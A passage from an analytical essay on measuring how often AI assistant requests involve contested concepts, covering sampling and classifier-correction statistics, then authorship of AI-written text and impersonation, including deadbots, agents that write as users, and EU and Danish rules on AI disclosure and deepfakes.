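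Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, explain why definitions can't settle every case. "Harmful" is ambiguous between physical, emotional and reputational harm, and a definition can choose one. But "emotional harm" is still vague, because people can disagree about whether a particular remark is bad enough to count. They also discuss an experiment in which several AI models judged scenarios by the written principles Anthropic uses in training. The models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. The experimenters wanted to refine the rules until the disagreement went away, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement shows that several moral positions are defensible.

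They may be right about that principle, which is very open-ended. But models can also disagree because of quirks in their training, so their disagreement is weaker evidence than disagreement among people who have explained their views.

### A two-stage sample

Coders who read a plain random sample would spend most of their time on recipes and spreadsheets, so researchers use a two-stage sample instead. An inexpensive classifier first sorts all requests into two groups, or strata, by whether they are likely to involve one of the four concepts. Coders then read a random sample from each group, and the researchers weight the results by group size.

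The numbers in this example are invented:

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Requests read | Contested | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to involve a concept | 25% | 400 | 40 (10%) | 2.5% |
| The rest | 75% | 400 | 1 (0.25%) | 0.19% |
| All requests | 100% | 800 | | 2.7% |

The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance, is about 0.42 percentage points. A simple random sample would need nearly 1,500 requests to reach the same standard error.

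The 400 requests in the second row protect the estimate from the classifier's mistakes, even though coders found only one case among them. If the classifier puts a contested request in the wrong stratum, coders may still find it, and the weights account for it. A study that examines only the requests that pass its screen lacks this safeguard.

One case in 400 also gives a very imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.006% to 1.4%. Even if the coders had found no cases, the rate in the rest of the traffic could still be above zero. If a share p of requests is contested, the chance of finding none in 400 is (1 − p)^400. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so the coders could rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same limit (3/400 = 0.75%).

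Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons who had not yet had an adverse event with a procedure. They credit it to Hanley and restrict it to samples of more than 30. In the example, a limit of 0.75% on three quarters of the traffic could add as much as 0.56 percentage points to the 2.5% from the likely stratum. To lower the limit to 0.1%, coders would have to read 3,000 requests from that three quarters and find no contested ones.

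Researchers with many strata should not add up the limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining them makes the overall estimate even more pessimistic, since the strata are unlikely to all be at their worst at once.

All of these figures are shares of requests, so they leave open how many users ever make a contested one.

### Correcting a classifier's count

A company might want a new estimate every month in every language, which is more than coders can read. It could have a classifier answer the question for each message and count the flags, but some flags will be wrong and some contested messages will have none. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves alone, so:

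flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

flagged share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

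Suppose the classifier flags 3% of messages and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The result then depends almost entirely on its specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected true share | Flagged messages that are real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 68% |
| 0.98 | 1.3% | 34% |
| 0.97 | 0% | none |

The last column is sensitivity × true share / flagged share, a standard formula that also appears in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. At a specificity of 0.97, the classifier would flag 3% of messages even if none were contested, so the whole count could consist of mistakes. Sensitivity matters much less here, because in a rare category a tiny error rate among the many non-cases produces as many flags as the real cases do. Lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 would raise the estimate in the middle row only from 1.3% to 1.5%.

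Researchers therefore need to know the specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point, and small validation samples are too imprecise for that. The ChatGPT study used 149 messages for validation. Even if a classifier made no false flags on 149 non-cases, its false-flag rate could still be as high as 2% by the rule of three. That is nearly as large as the study's combined share for relationship talk and role play.

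Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women and girls who took a rapid HIV test in an East African study, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. The specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

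Their variance formula shows how many labelled messages would be needed to validate a contested-request classifier. For the middle row of the table, with 100,000 classified messages, the standard error would be 0.8 points on an estimate of 1.3% if the researchers measured sensitivity on 100 cases and specificity on 500 non-cases. Almost all of that error comes from uncertainty about the specificity, and reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 10,000 labelled non-cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to allocate validation labels to shorten the interval. For a rare category, most of the labels should go to non-cases.

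Researchers who use language models as classifiers already run into these limits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured the model's specificity as 91 out of 94, or 0.968, and therefore set any corrected share to zero when the model had flagged less than 3.2%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film catalogue where specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A negative rate is clearly wrong, but a specificity estimate that is one point too high produces a believable rate, so the error is harder to notice.

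A classifier that flags almost nothing is no better. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents. In one setting the judge flagged none, and no formula can recover a true share from a count of zero. The paper's corrected figures are also only rough, because the judge's sensitivity was for patterns of defects and its flagged share was for single turns. The same mismatch would arise if researchers measured sensitivity on whole conversations and then counted flagged messages.

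Error rates measured on one set of conversations may not apply to another, either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when researchers reuse them. The correction divides by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which he uses to summarise a classifier's quality, so a small J magnifies every error. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was more accurate. Similarly, error rates from WildChat may be wrong for ChatGPT, and an apparent rise in companionship between 2025 and 2026 might only mean that people had started to phrase things in ways the classifier flags more often.

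### Prediction-powered inference

A later method does without sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the classifier's share in the full sample. They then subtract its average error in a smaller sample that people have labelled:

estimate = flagged share in the full sample − (flagged share − coders' share in the labelled sample)

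In another invented example, a classifier flags 3.0% of 100,000 messages. Coders label another 2,000 random messages from the same traffic and find that 26 (1.3%) are contested. The classifier flags 60 of those 2,000 (3.0%), so it overcounts by 1.7 percentage points. Subtracting 1.7 points from the 3.0% flagged in the 100,000 messages gives an estimate of 1.3%. The basic method requires no assumption about how the classifier goes wrong, but the coders' sample has to represent the traffic.

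Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the classifier is perfect. A tuned version gives the classifier less weight when its labels are less informative. When they estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, the tuned version's 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

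Their simulations only cover true shares between 10% and 90%, and at 1.3% the picture changes. Suppose 21 of the classifier's 60 flags in the labelled sample are right and 39 are wrong. Every method in the table then gives an estimate of 1.3%, but with different standard errors:

| Method, with 2,000 labels each | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.42 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.33 points |
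| The coders' labels alone, without the classifier | 0.25 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.22 points |
| Two-stage sample: coders read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged messages | 0.16 points |

Here both Rogan–Gladen and the basic prediction-powered method do worse than ignoring the classifier, because its false flags outnumber the real cases and using it adds more noise than it removes. The tuned version of the prediction-powered method helps a little. The classifier is most useful for choosing which messages the coders read, so the two-stage sample seems the better first choice for a rare category like this one.

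### What the logs hide

Even careful sampling can't reveal a dispute that leaves no trace in the log. Suppose a user asks an assistant to forget their brother's illness, and the assistant deletes its note about it and answers "Done". The log contains only the request and a quick reply. The question of whether deleting the note counts as forgetting never comes up, because the assistant has acted as if it does.

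Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it ambiguity collapse when a model picks one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people usually settle or contest its meaning. They accept that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful, and they don't estimate how often the choice does harm. Researchers counting contested concepts cannot find them by searching for complaints or clarifying questions, because a smoother reply leaves less evidence of the dispute.

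The reply may also influence the coders. Someone who reads "Done" under a request is likely to think the request is simple. So coders should judge the request before they see the reply, and they should never see the classifier's verdict. In the audit of AI recommenders, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which according to the write-up pulls labels towards that verdict.

A classifier can collapse a concept in the same way. In 2023 a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case, and that a "yes" or "no" from the model would not show this. They also describe a remedy from content moderation, in which the model judges each case several times under different paraphrases of the same policy, and cases with conflicting verdicts go to people.

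This would make a good first stage for the two-stage sample, since requests with conflicting verdicts are an obvious place to look for disputes. But a model can also give the same confident verdict under every paraphrase of a question that divides people, so coders would still have to read some of the requests where its verdict stayed the same.

The last message of a conversation also often omits details the user gave earlier. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, measured this in 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection of chats between recruited participants and various models. He used simple rules to search the users' messages for nine kinds of detail, such as a budget, a place, a correction or a request for evidence. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, at least one kind appeared earlier but not in the last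 message. In conversations with five or more user messages, the figures were 72.2% and 71.0%.

These percentages do not measure how often a message omits the detail that decides whether a contested concept applies. None of the nine kinds of detail concerns who will sign a text or whether a character is a real person, and keyword rules produce both false positives and false negatives. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that studies AI search, also did not test whether the missing details would have changed the assistant's answers. Still, users who don't repeat their budget in every message probably don't repeat "this is for my minister" either. A coder who sees only "Shorter, please" cannot tell whether the request involves authorship, impersonation or neither. Even the ten earlier messages that the ChatGPT classifier could see may not be enough, since in a long conversation the user may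 well have given the relevant detail before that.

Coders should therefore read the whole conversation, and even then some facts will be missing. The user may have given the assistant relevant details in another conversation last month. Coders also can't tell from the log whether the employee rewrote the apology after copying it into her email program, sent it as it was or decided to apologise in person.

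## Authorship: text written or edited for someone to sign

Authorship has the largest contact share of the four concepts because writing is one of the main uses of assistants. Chatterji and colleagues found that Writing made up 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 and 24% a year later. The number of Writing messages still more than tripled over that year, because total messages grew more than fivefold.

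Writing is the most common topic of work-related messages, at about 40%. Work-related messages were 27% of all messages in June 2025, so writing for work made up roughly 11% of the total and a little under half of all Writing messages. The other Writing messages include students' essays and birthday cards.

Writing remains one of the main uses in the 2026 releases, though its share may have fallen further since 2025. In May, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that creating written and visual materials still led work-related use on consumer plans, although it had decreased over time. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, listed writing among the three leading uses worldwide, ahead of Multimedia. The September data in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) again show that writing is more common at work than elsewhere.

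### How much of it will carry the user's name

Over the full ChatGPT study period, Writing averaged 28.1% of messages. Editing or critiquing the user's own text made up 10.6% of all messages, and translation made up 4.5%. Fiction was the smallest of the five Writing categories.

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that two thirds of Writing messages ask ChatGPT to modify text that the user supplied. That figure looks too high, because they count arguments and summaries as modified text. OpenAI's published instructions for the classifier define the category for arguments and summaries as covering topics "not provided in detail by the user", and one of the examples is a request for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln. A student's request for a complete essay would therefore count as editing in the higher figure. Editing and translation alone make up 54% of Writing messages.

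Some translations and summaries will never carry anyone's name, such as "Happy Birthday" in Hindi or a summary of the Book of Matthew. Leaving out both categories entirely would cut the average from 28% to about 20%, and the mid-2025 figure from 24% to about 17% if the mix stayed the same. A rough contact share of 17% to 24% of messages therefore seems reasonable for authorship. This range misses some requests that the classifier puts in other categories, such as slides for a tax law conference, which it counts as Multimedia. It also includes letters for somebody else to sign, which belong under impersonation.

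Tutoring or teaching made up another 10.2% of messages, but most of these don't belong in the contact share for authorship. Typical examples are questions about derivatives or the causes of the French Revolution. A student may use the answer in an essay, but she still has to write the essay herself.

### Five things an author does

When someone writes a letter without help, she produces the words, comes up with the ideas, is responsible for the content, gets any credit and owns the copyright. People call her the author without asking which of these makes her one.

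Ghostwriting separates these roles. The politician with the ghostwritten memoir supplies the story, answers for it and takes the credit, but the hired writer writes the words, and a contract determines who owns the copyright. Employment can separate them too. Under US law, the employer counts as the author of what employees write as part of their jobs, even if no manager has read it.

An assistant can take over some of these roles but not others. The table shows a typical division for five requests, assuming that the assistant does everything the user asks and the user signs the result:

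| Request | Who produces the words | Who supplies the ideas | Who answers for it | Is credit at stake? | Does copyright matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread my article | User | User | User | Yes | Often |
| Translate my letter | Assistant | User | User | Rarely | Rarely |
| Write my cover letter | Assistant | Both | User | Yes | No |
| Write a condolence note | Assistant | Mostly the assistant | User | Yes | No |
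| Write my essay for a course | Assistant | Mostly the assistant | User | Yes | Rarely |

The user is responsible for the text in every row, because an assistant can't lose a job over a false claim in a cover letter or fail a course. For anyone who thinks an author is simply whoever is responsible for a text, the user is clearly the author in all five cases. Disagreement arises because other people think some of the other roles matter too.

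### Which of the five requests are contested

Proofreading is hardly contested. Correcting the commas doesn't make a copy editor the author, whether the editor is a person or an AI. But the classifier's editing category also covers requests for "enhancements" to a draft speech, and a user who accepts all of them may keep few of his own sentences. People can disagree about when editing turns into writing, but they would disagree in the same way about a human editor. Editing, the largest category of Writing, therefore probably adds very little to the breakdown share.

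Someone who has an AI assistant translate her letter to a landlord into Spanish is still its author in the ordinary sense, although she chose none of the Spanish words. Literary translators claim credit for their wording, but nobody will claim it for this letter. She answers for sentences she can't read, just as people who relied on human translators did.

Cover letters are more contested because employers read them partly as samples of the applicant's writing. Some people will say that a letter written by an assistant misrepresents the applicant, and others that only the facts about her career have to be hers. Help from careers advisers and friends already raised this question. AI has made such help almost free, so employers can no longer assume that most applicants wrote their own letters. The letters are therefore less informative, though what counts as having written one is no less clear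 than before.

The condolence note is the hardest case for the human-helper test, since the result depends on which human helper we choose. As with the apology to the boss, people disagree about whether the words must be the sender's own. If a mutual friend had drafted the note, some objectors might relent, because somebody who knew the dead man would have thought about what to say. On this comparison, AI has caused part of the dispute by producing kind words that don't come from anyone's sympathy. But if we compare the assistant to an employee of a greeting card company, the difference disappears, because that writer never met the dead man either.

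A student who submits an essay for a grade clearly has not written it if an assistant wrote it from start to finish, just as she would not have written an essay she bought. Teachers disagree about lesser help, such as suggesting an outline, raising objections or rewriting two weak paragraphs, as they disagreed about help from parents and private tutors before AI assistants existed. Authorship is more contested for a graded essay than for a translated letter, and more depends on the answer.

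### What people do when they sign AI text

These judgements about the five cases rest on argument rather than measurement. They assume that people treat an assistant much as they would treat a human ghostwriter, and experiments can test at least that assumption.

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, report two such experiments. In July 2022, 30 native English speakers each produced four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York, and uploaded them to a website that looked like a blog. They produced each postcard in a different way:

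- They wrote one themselves.
- They received one from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and could change up to 30 words.
- They chose one of three postcards from GPT-3.
- They received a single postcard from GPT-3 and could not change it.

The upload form had an empty author field, so participants could name themselves, the AI, both or anybody else. They also rated whom the text should belong to on a scale from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"), and used similar scales to rate who had controlled the content and who had taken the lead in writing.

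Draxler and colleagues found that participants did not see themselves as the owners or authors of text the AI had written, but often published it without naming the AI as an author. This mismatch is the "AI ghostwriter effect". The more influence participants had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs.

The experiment also tested whether people feel more like the author when the text sounds like them. Half of the participants received postcards from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on their own writing. The others received standard postcards but were told that the model was personalised. The training worked to some extent, as participants with personalised postcards rated their agreement that they would have written something similar at an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.5 in the other group. But personalisation did not change the ghostwriter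 effect, though with only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

A second experiment, with 96 participants, compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter. Participants were more likely to say that a text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human, so the gap between whom they considered the owner and whom they named as the author was larger for the human than for the AI. They gave similar reasons for not naming either one as an author.

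This supports the view that most authorship disputes are inherited. People treated the assistant as a ghostwriter with a somewhat weaker claim to authorship. If they had seen AI text as a new kind of case, they might have given new reasons for how they signed it.

The experiments have limits as evidence about contested concepts. They measure a mismatch between what a person thinks and what that same person declares, not disagreement between different people. Someone may sign a postcard because people customarily sign postcards, and have no view on who its author is. The ownership question also mixes several roles. Draxler and colleagues use the answer to measure how far participants felt like authors, but a person might think a text should belong to her because she paid for the service. The postcards were also about an imaginary trip and were written before ChatGPT existed. People who have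 since drafted hundreds of emails with an assistant might answer differently.

### AI-assisted text that reaches readers

Usage studies count requests, but users throw away many drafts and rewrite others. As a check, researchers can estimate how much of the text in circulation involved an AI.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of AI-assisted text in four collections with data from January 2022 to September 2024: 687,241 consumer complaints about financial companies, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304.3 million job postings and 15,919 United Nations press releases. The method does not identify which individual texts came from an AI.

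It works by comparing word frequencies. The researchers take texts from before ChatGPT as human writing, have a model write texts of the same kind, and calculate how often each word occurs in both sets. They treat the new collection as a mixture in which a share α comes from AI:

frequency in the collection = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

The estimate of α, the share of AI passages in the collection, is the value that makes the collection's words most likely. In an invented example with one word, "underscores" appears in 1% of human passages, 5% of AI passages and 1.6% of passages in the new collection, so α = (1.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 15%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single word as a very poor classifier (5% sensitivity, 99% specificity). The real method combines many words to make the estimate precise.

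| Type of text | Latest data | Estimated AI-assisted share | Estimate before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | August 2024 | 17.7% | 1.5% |
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% | 2–3% |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | September 2024 | 16.4% | 2–3% |
| LinkedIn job postings by small firms | October 2023 | 5–10% | 0–2% |

The last column shows false positives, since hardly anyone could have used such tools then. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers the same estimates, tests the method directly on mixtures of human and AI complaints with known shares. The method estimated 1.8% when the true share was zero and 4.6% when it was 2.5%. An error of two points matters little for press releases on Newswire, but it could account for half or more of the 3–4% that Liang and colleagues estimate for LinkedIn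 postings as a whole.

In UN press releases, the estimate rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. In small firms' job postings, the estimate reached 10–15% for some types of job at firms founded after 2015, but mostly stayed below 5% at firms founded before 1980.

Growth slowed in all four kinds of text from late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that everyone who wanted to use AI may already have been using it, or that newer models had become harder to detect. The number of ChatGPT Writing messages more than tripled in the year from July 2024, so use had probably not reached a lasting limit. But the two studies overlap by only a few months, and the extra messages may have been for private emails that never appear in such collections.

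These percentages can't confirm or refute the estimate above of 17% to 24% of messages, because they are shares of what people publish or file, not of what people ask an assistant to do. The similarity between the numbers is a coincidence. Word frequencies also don't show who had the ideas or checked the facts, and light proofreading probably changes too few words to be detected.

They do show that AI is common in texts whose authorship hardly anyone disputes. A press release speaks for an organisation, and readers don't expect the executive it quotes to have written the quotation. Job postings usually name no author at all. Complaints are more personal, because one customer describes what a bank did to her. But the bank and the regulator care whether her account is true, and she is responsible for that no matter who chose the words. The AI-assisted share of complaints was 19.9% in areas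 where fewer people have degrees and 17.4% elsewhere. People who file complaints in these areas may not be typical of their neighbours, but the difference is consistent with AI giving people help they once needed a lawyer or an educated relative for.

### Where ghostwriting norms stop working

One could argue from this that society already has rules for text that somebody else wrote. Whoever signs a text answers for it, and nobody has to name the helper unless readers rely on the signer having written it. These rules cover the work emails, job postings and press releases that make up much of AI-assisted writing. Critics point to schools, journals and courts, which have had to make new rules for AI.

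Schoolwork is weaker evidence of dispute about authorship than it seems. Ghostwriting was never acceptable for graded work, because the grade is meant to measure what the student can do. Anthropic's 2025 study covered 574,740 Claude.ai conversations from accounts with university email addresses. In about 47% of them, the student wanted an answer or a finished text with little discussion. Some asked for answers to multiple-choice questions, or for help rewriting a text to evade plagiarism software. A student who wants to fool the software presumably knows that her teacher would not accept the text as hers, so such a request looks more like deceit than a dispute about authorship.

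The 47% also includes plenty of legitimate use. A student may want a direct answer to check her own, and the study could not show what she submitted or what her course allowed. The assistant usually doesn't know this either. If a teacher permits AI for outlines but not for paragraphs, the assistant is missing a fact about the course, and it could ask the student for it without having a view on what authorship is.

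Journals had to decide whether an AI assistant can be an author, a question that human ghostwriters do not raise. Draxler and colleagues describe the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, under which an author must contribute significantly to the work, draft or critically revise it, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. Unethical practices such as ghostwriting had prompted criteria of this kind. An assistant can draft and revise but can't take responsibility, yet a few scientific papers had listed an AI as an author. *Nature* and the preprint server arXiv responded with policies against this and recommended that researchers mention the tool in the methods section. The roles of an author were no longer all filled together, so the publishers made a rule about which one was essential, as speakers can do with "mother". Once such a rule exists,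 a request to polish a scientific abstract need not involve any dispute.

The comparison with ghostwriters fails most clearly in law. A human ghostwriter can sell or assign the rights to a text, but a text that an assistant wrote from a short prompt may have no legal author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control over the output to be its authors. People can still claim copyright in the parts they wrote themselves and in their creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI material.

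In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The court held that US copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling does not decide how much a person has to contribute to count as the author when an AI does the rest. In 2023, a Beijing court had accepted that a man was the author of a picture he generated with AI, because he chose the prompts and settings. This is concept breakdown in the full sense, because informed people disagree about whether prompting can amount to authorship but would agree that a hired illustrator was the author.

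Ghostwriting norms seem to settle who the author is in most ordinary requests, including nearly all editing and most writing for work. Copyright is an exception, but it matters only for texts that someone might want to sell or stop others from copying. Fiction is the most obvious example and the smallest category of Writing, although companies may also care about advertising copy and reports. Even then, the assistant would normally write the same chapter for a novelist whoever turns out to own it. The dispute over ownership affects what the assistant should say only when the novelist asks whether she can register the book as her own work. A good answer would then explain which parts the Copyright Office is likely to accept.

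## Impersonation: speaking as a real person

The ChatGPT study has no category for impersonation, so these requests are spread across fiction, personal writing and role play. A lifelike picture of a politician would count as image creation, and a recording in his voice as other media. All of these categories also include requests that involve no real person. The classifier's examples of role play, such as a Klingon and a dungeon master, include no real people.

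Chatterji and colleagues found that games and role play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. Impersonation could be more common than that, because the figure leaves out letters written for somebody else to sign. Personal writing was more common than translation, which made up 4.5% of messages. If one in ten personal writing messages were for somebody else to sign (a guess), they would outnumber the messages for games and role play.

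Adding a category for impersonation might not fix this. OpenAI's filter removes personal details before the classifier sees a message, and sometimes only a name shows that the person is real. Clio's summaries also leave out names. This doesn't matter for one cluster that Tamkin and colleagues list, users who want Claude to run tabletop games as Dungeon Master. But if a cluster of users wanted to talk to a particular singer, the summary would mention only "a singer", and readers couldn't tell whether she exists.

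### Four features of impersonation

If a man phones a bank, gives another customer's name and asks for a transfer, everyone will call this impersonation. He takes on a real person's identity without the customer's consent, he means to deceive, and the clerk believes him.

People separated these features long before AI. An impressionist uses a politician's voice without permission, but nobody in the theatre thinks the politician is on stage. A secretary who answers letters in her employer's name has permission, and the recipients may well believe the employer wrote every word. Neither is impersonation in the sense that would concern the bank.

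Researchers now deliberately separate the features. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which participants chatted separately with an author and with an AI that imitated him, and learned only after the session that one was an AI. The author knowingly played against his imitator, so the study could test whether people believed the AI without hiding the imitation from him. His consent could not cover the other people who appear in his messages. A facilitator watched each session and could stop it if, for instance, the AI mentioned a friend's name.

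In *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), researchers simulated social media influencers who had consented to the use of their data for research. The paper recommends that any commercial version simulate only influencers who authorise it, have a person review sensitive replies before publication, and let influencers switch off their persona or withdraw consent. If people must be able to withdraw consent, simulating the dead is difficult to reconcile with that requirement because they cannot do so.

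### Five requests

The table shows how the features typically combine in five requests.

| Request | Whose identity? | Has that person agreed? | Does the user mean to deceive? | What does the audience believe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rap in the style of Drake | Only Drake's manner | No | No | That it imitates Drake |
| A practice interview with a finance minister | The minister's | No | No | That it is an exercise |
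| A letter for a manager to sign | The manager's | Yes | No | That the manager stands behind it |
| A talk with a late father | The father's | Usually nobody asked him | No | That the father is dead |
| An agent that answers messages from the user's account | The user's | Yes | Sometimes | Often, that the user wrote them |

It is debatable whether the rap belongs in the contact share. The border rule covers a real person's words, voice or likeness, and a rap about the ocean doesn't have to use any of them. It seems better to exclude written imitations of style but include a recording that sounds like Drake. Some people think copying an artist's style takes something from him, but they can make the same complaint about a human parodist.

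The interview counts toward the contact share, but it is hard to find anything in it to dispute. A journalist could ask a colleague to play the minister, and nobody would accuse the colleague of posing as him. The assistant may invent opinions the minister does not hold, which is a good reason to warn the journalist. If she later prints the answers as quotations, she is fabricating an interview, even if the assistant made up the words.

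If the manager asked for the letter, the assistant is doing a secretary's job, but otherwise the employee is forging it. The assistant often can't tell whether he asked, but that is a missing fact about the office, so the letter adds nothing to the breakdown share.

### Talking to the dead

*Remember You* (2026) describes "deadbots", chatbots that imitate a dead person's personality and way of writing, and sometimes the person's voice. Developers train them on the chat logs, emails, social media posts and recordings the person left behind. The paper contrasts them with photographs and graves, which can't answer. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) uses a related term, "generative ghosts", for AI agents that are trained on a dead person's data and can produce new content and sometimes act on their own.

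People who know how a deadbot works can still disagree about whether it impersonates the dead person. Some see it as a memorial, more like a box of letters than an impostor, because the material came from the dead person and nobody is pretending to be them. Others will say that it attributes statements to someone who never made them and can't object.

Suppose the son instead hired an actor who had studied his father's letters. People would still disagree about whether this was healthy or respectful, but hardly anyone would deny that the actor was impersonating the father. With the deadbot, people also disagree about whether it is impersonation. Impersonators used to be people with their own identities, and a deadbot may not have one. This looks like concept breakdown, and in Hopster and Löhr's terms it is an overlap, because "memorial" and "impersonation" both partly fit.

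The choice between the two can affect what the assistant should say. If the son asks "Are you proud of me?", an assistant giving a performance can answer in character. An assistant creating a memorial should not invent the father's approval, so it might instead quote what he wrote when his son graduated. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* notes that, in earlier work on chatbots and avatars, choices about voice and perspective affected whether people found a system authentic or trustworthy.

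*Designing Conversations with the Dead*, published in 2026, says its authors knew of no earlier user studies of people's direct experience with generative ghosts. Even a complete count of deadbot users would miss a man who gives an ordinary assistant three of his father's favourite sayings and asks it to talk like that, because nobody has trained a model on his father's data.

### When an agent writes as the user

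The border rules classify text written in the user's own name as authorship. That works when the user reads the draft and sends it herself. But an agent that answers her messages while she sleeps decides what to say, writes it and sends it, so it is speaking as her, a real person. A request for that counts under both authorship and impersonation.

A human secretary with access to the mailbox could do the same work. Some people will conclude that with permission, the replies are the user's own, whether a secretary or an agent wrote them. Others will object that a friend who writes about her divorce expects a human to read her message, and that a secretary, unlike an agent, would meet that expectation. The disagreement is partly new, and it matters in practice because the agent has to decide whether to tell the friend that she is talking to an AI.

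Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, settles this question in many cases. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that supply an AI system must design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies only if the AI communicates with the person directly, not through a human intermediary. It can therefore apply to an agent that writes to the friend, but not to an AI that drafts a letter for the manager to sign.

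*EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that the Commission's final guidelines require an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. An earlier draft also dealt with suppliers who can't tell whether their agent will interact with people. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* explains that such an agent should disclose that it is artificial wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable.

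The user's consent therefore does not entitle the agent to pass as her. But people can still disagree about where the duty begins, such as whether she is really an intermediary if she approves fifty replies with one click without reading any. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

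### Rules on likeness and voice

The AI Act's rule on deepfakes depends mainly on what the audience will believe. A deepfake is an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that closely resembles a person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make one must label it. The Commission lets them consider what the audience expects, so special effects in a film are unlikely to count as deepfakes. The law firm Covington, writing about the draft guidelines, notes that it doesn't matter whether the maker meant to deceive. Satire and fiction still need a label, but only one that does not spoil the work.

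Many requests to assistants fall outside this rule. Written imitations are not deepfakes, however convincing. A separate duty covers AI text, but only if someone publishes it without human review or editorial control to inform the public on matters of public interest. The labelling duties don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a son who has an assistant read a letter in his father's voice at home would not have to label the recording.

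Denmark's draft law takes a different approach, based on consent. Anyone who makes such an imitation available would need the consent of the person imitated, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). The protection would last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for caricature, satire, parody and pastiche. The rules were due to take effect in July 2026, but in June the EU's IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules* (2026) still described them as a proposal. Even the draft would probably allow a private talk with an imitation of a dead father, since nobody makes it available to others.

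The United States adopted a narrower federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in May 2025. According to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, the Act makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of someone without consent and with intent to cause harm. Platforms must have a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a report. In the EU, new bans on non-consensual deepfakes and on AI that generates child abuse material will apply only from 2 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

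Legislators based each of these rules on belief, consent or harm, much as journals chose a deciding feature for authorship, so no one has to decide what impersonation is in general. Where such a rule applies, an assistant can often follow it without settling the concept, which keeps the consequence share down. An assistant can't use these rules to answer the son's question about whether his father is proud of him.

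### What researchers have counted so far

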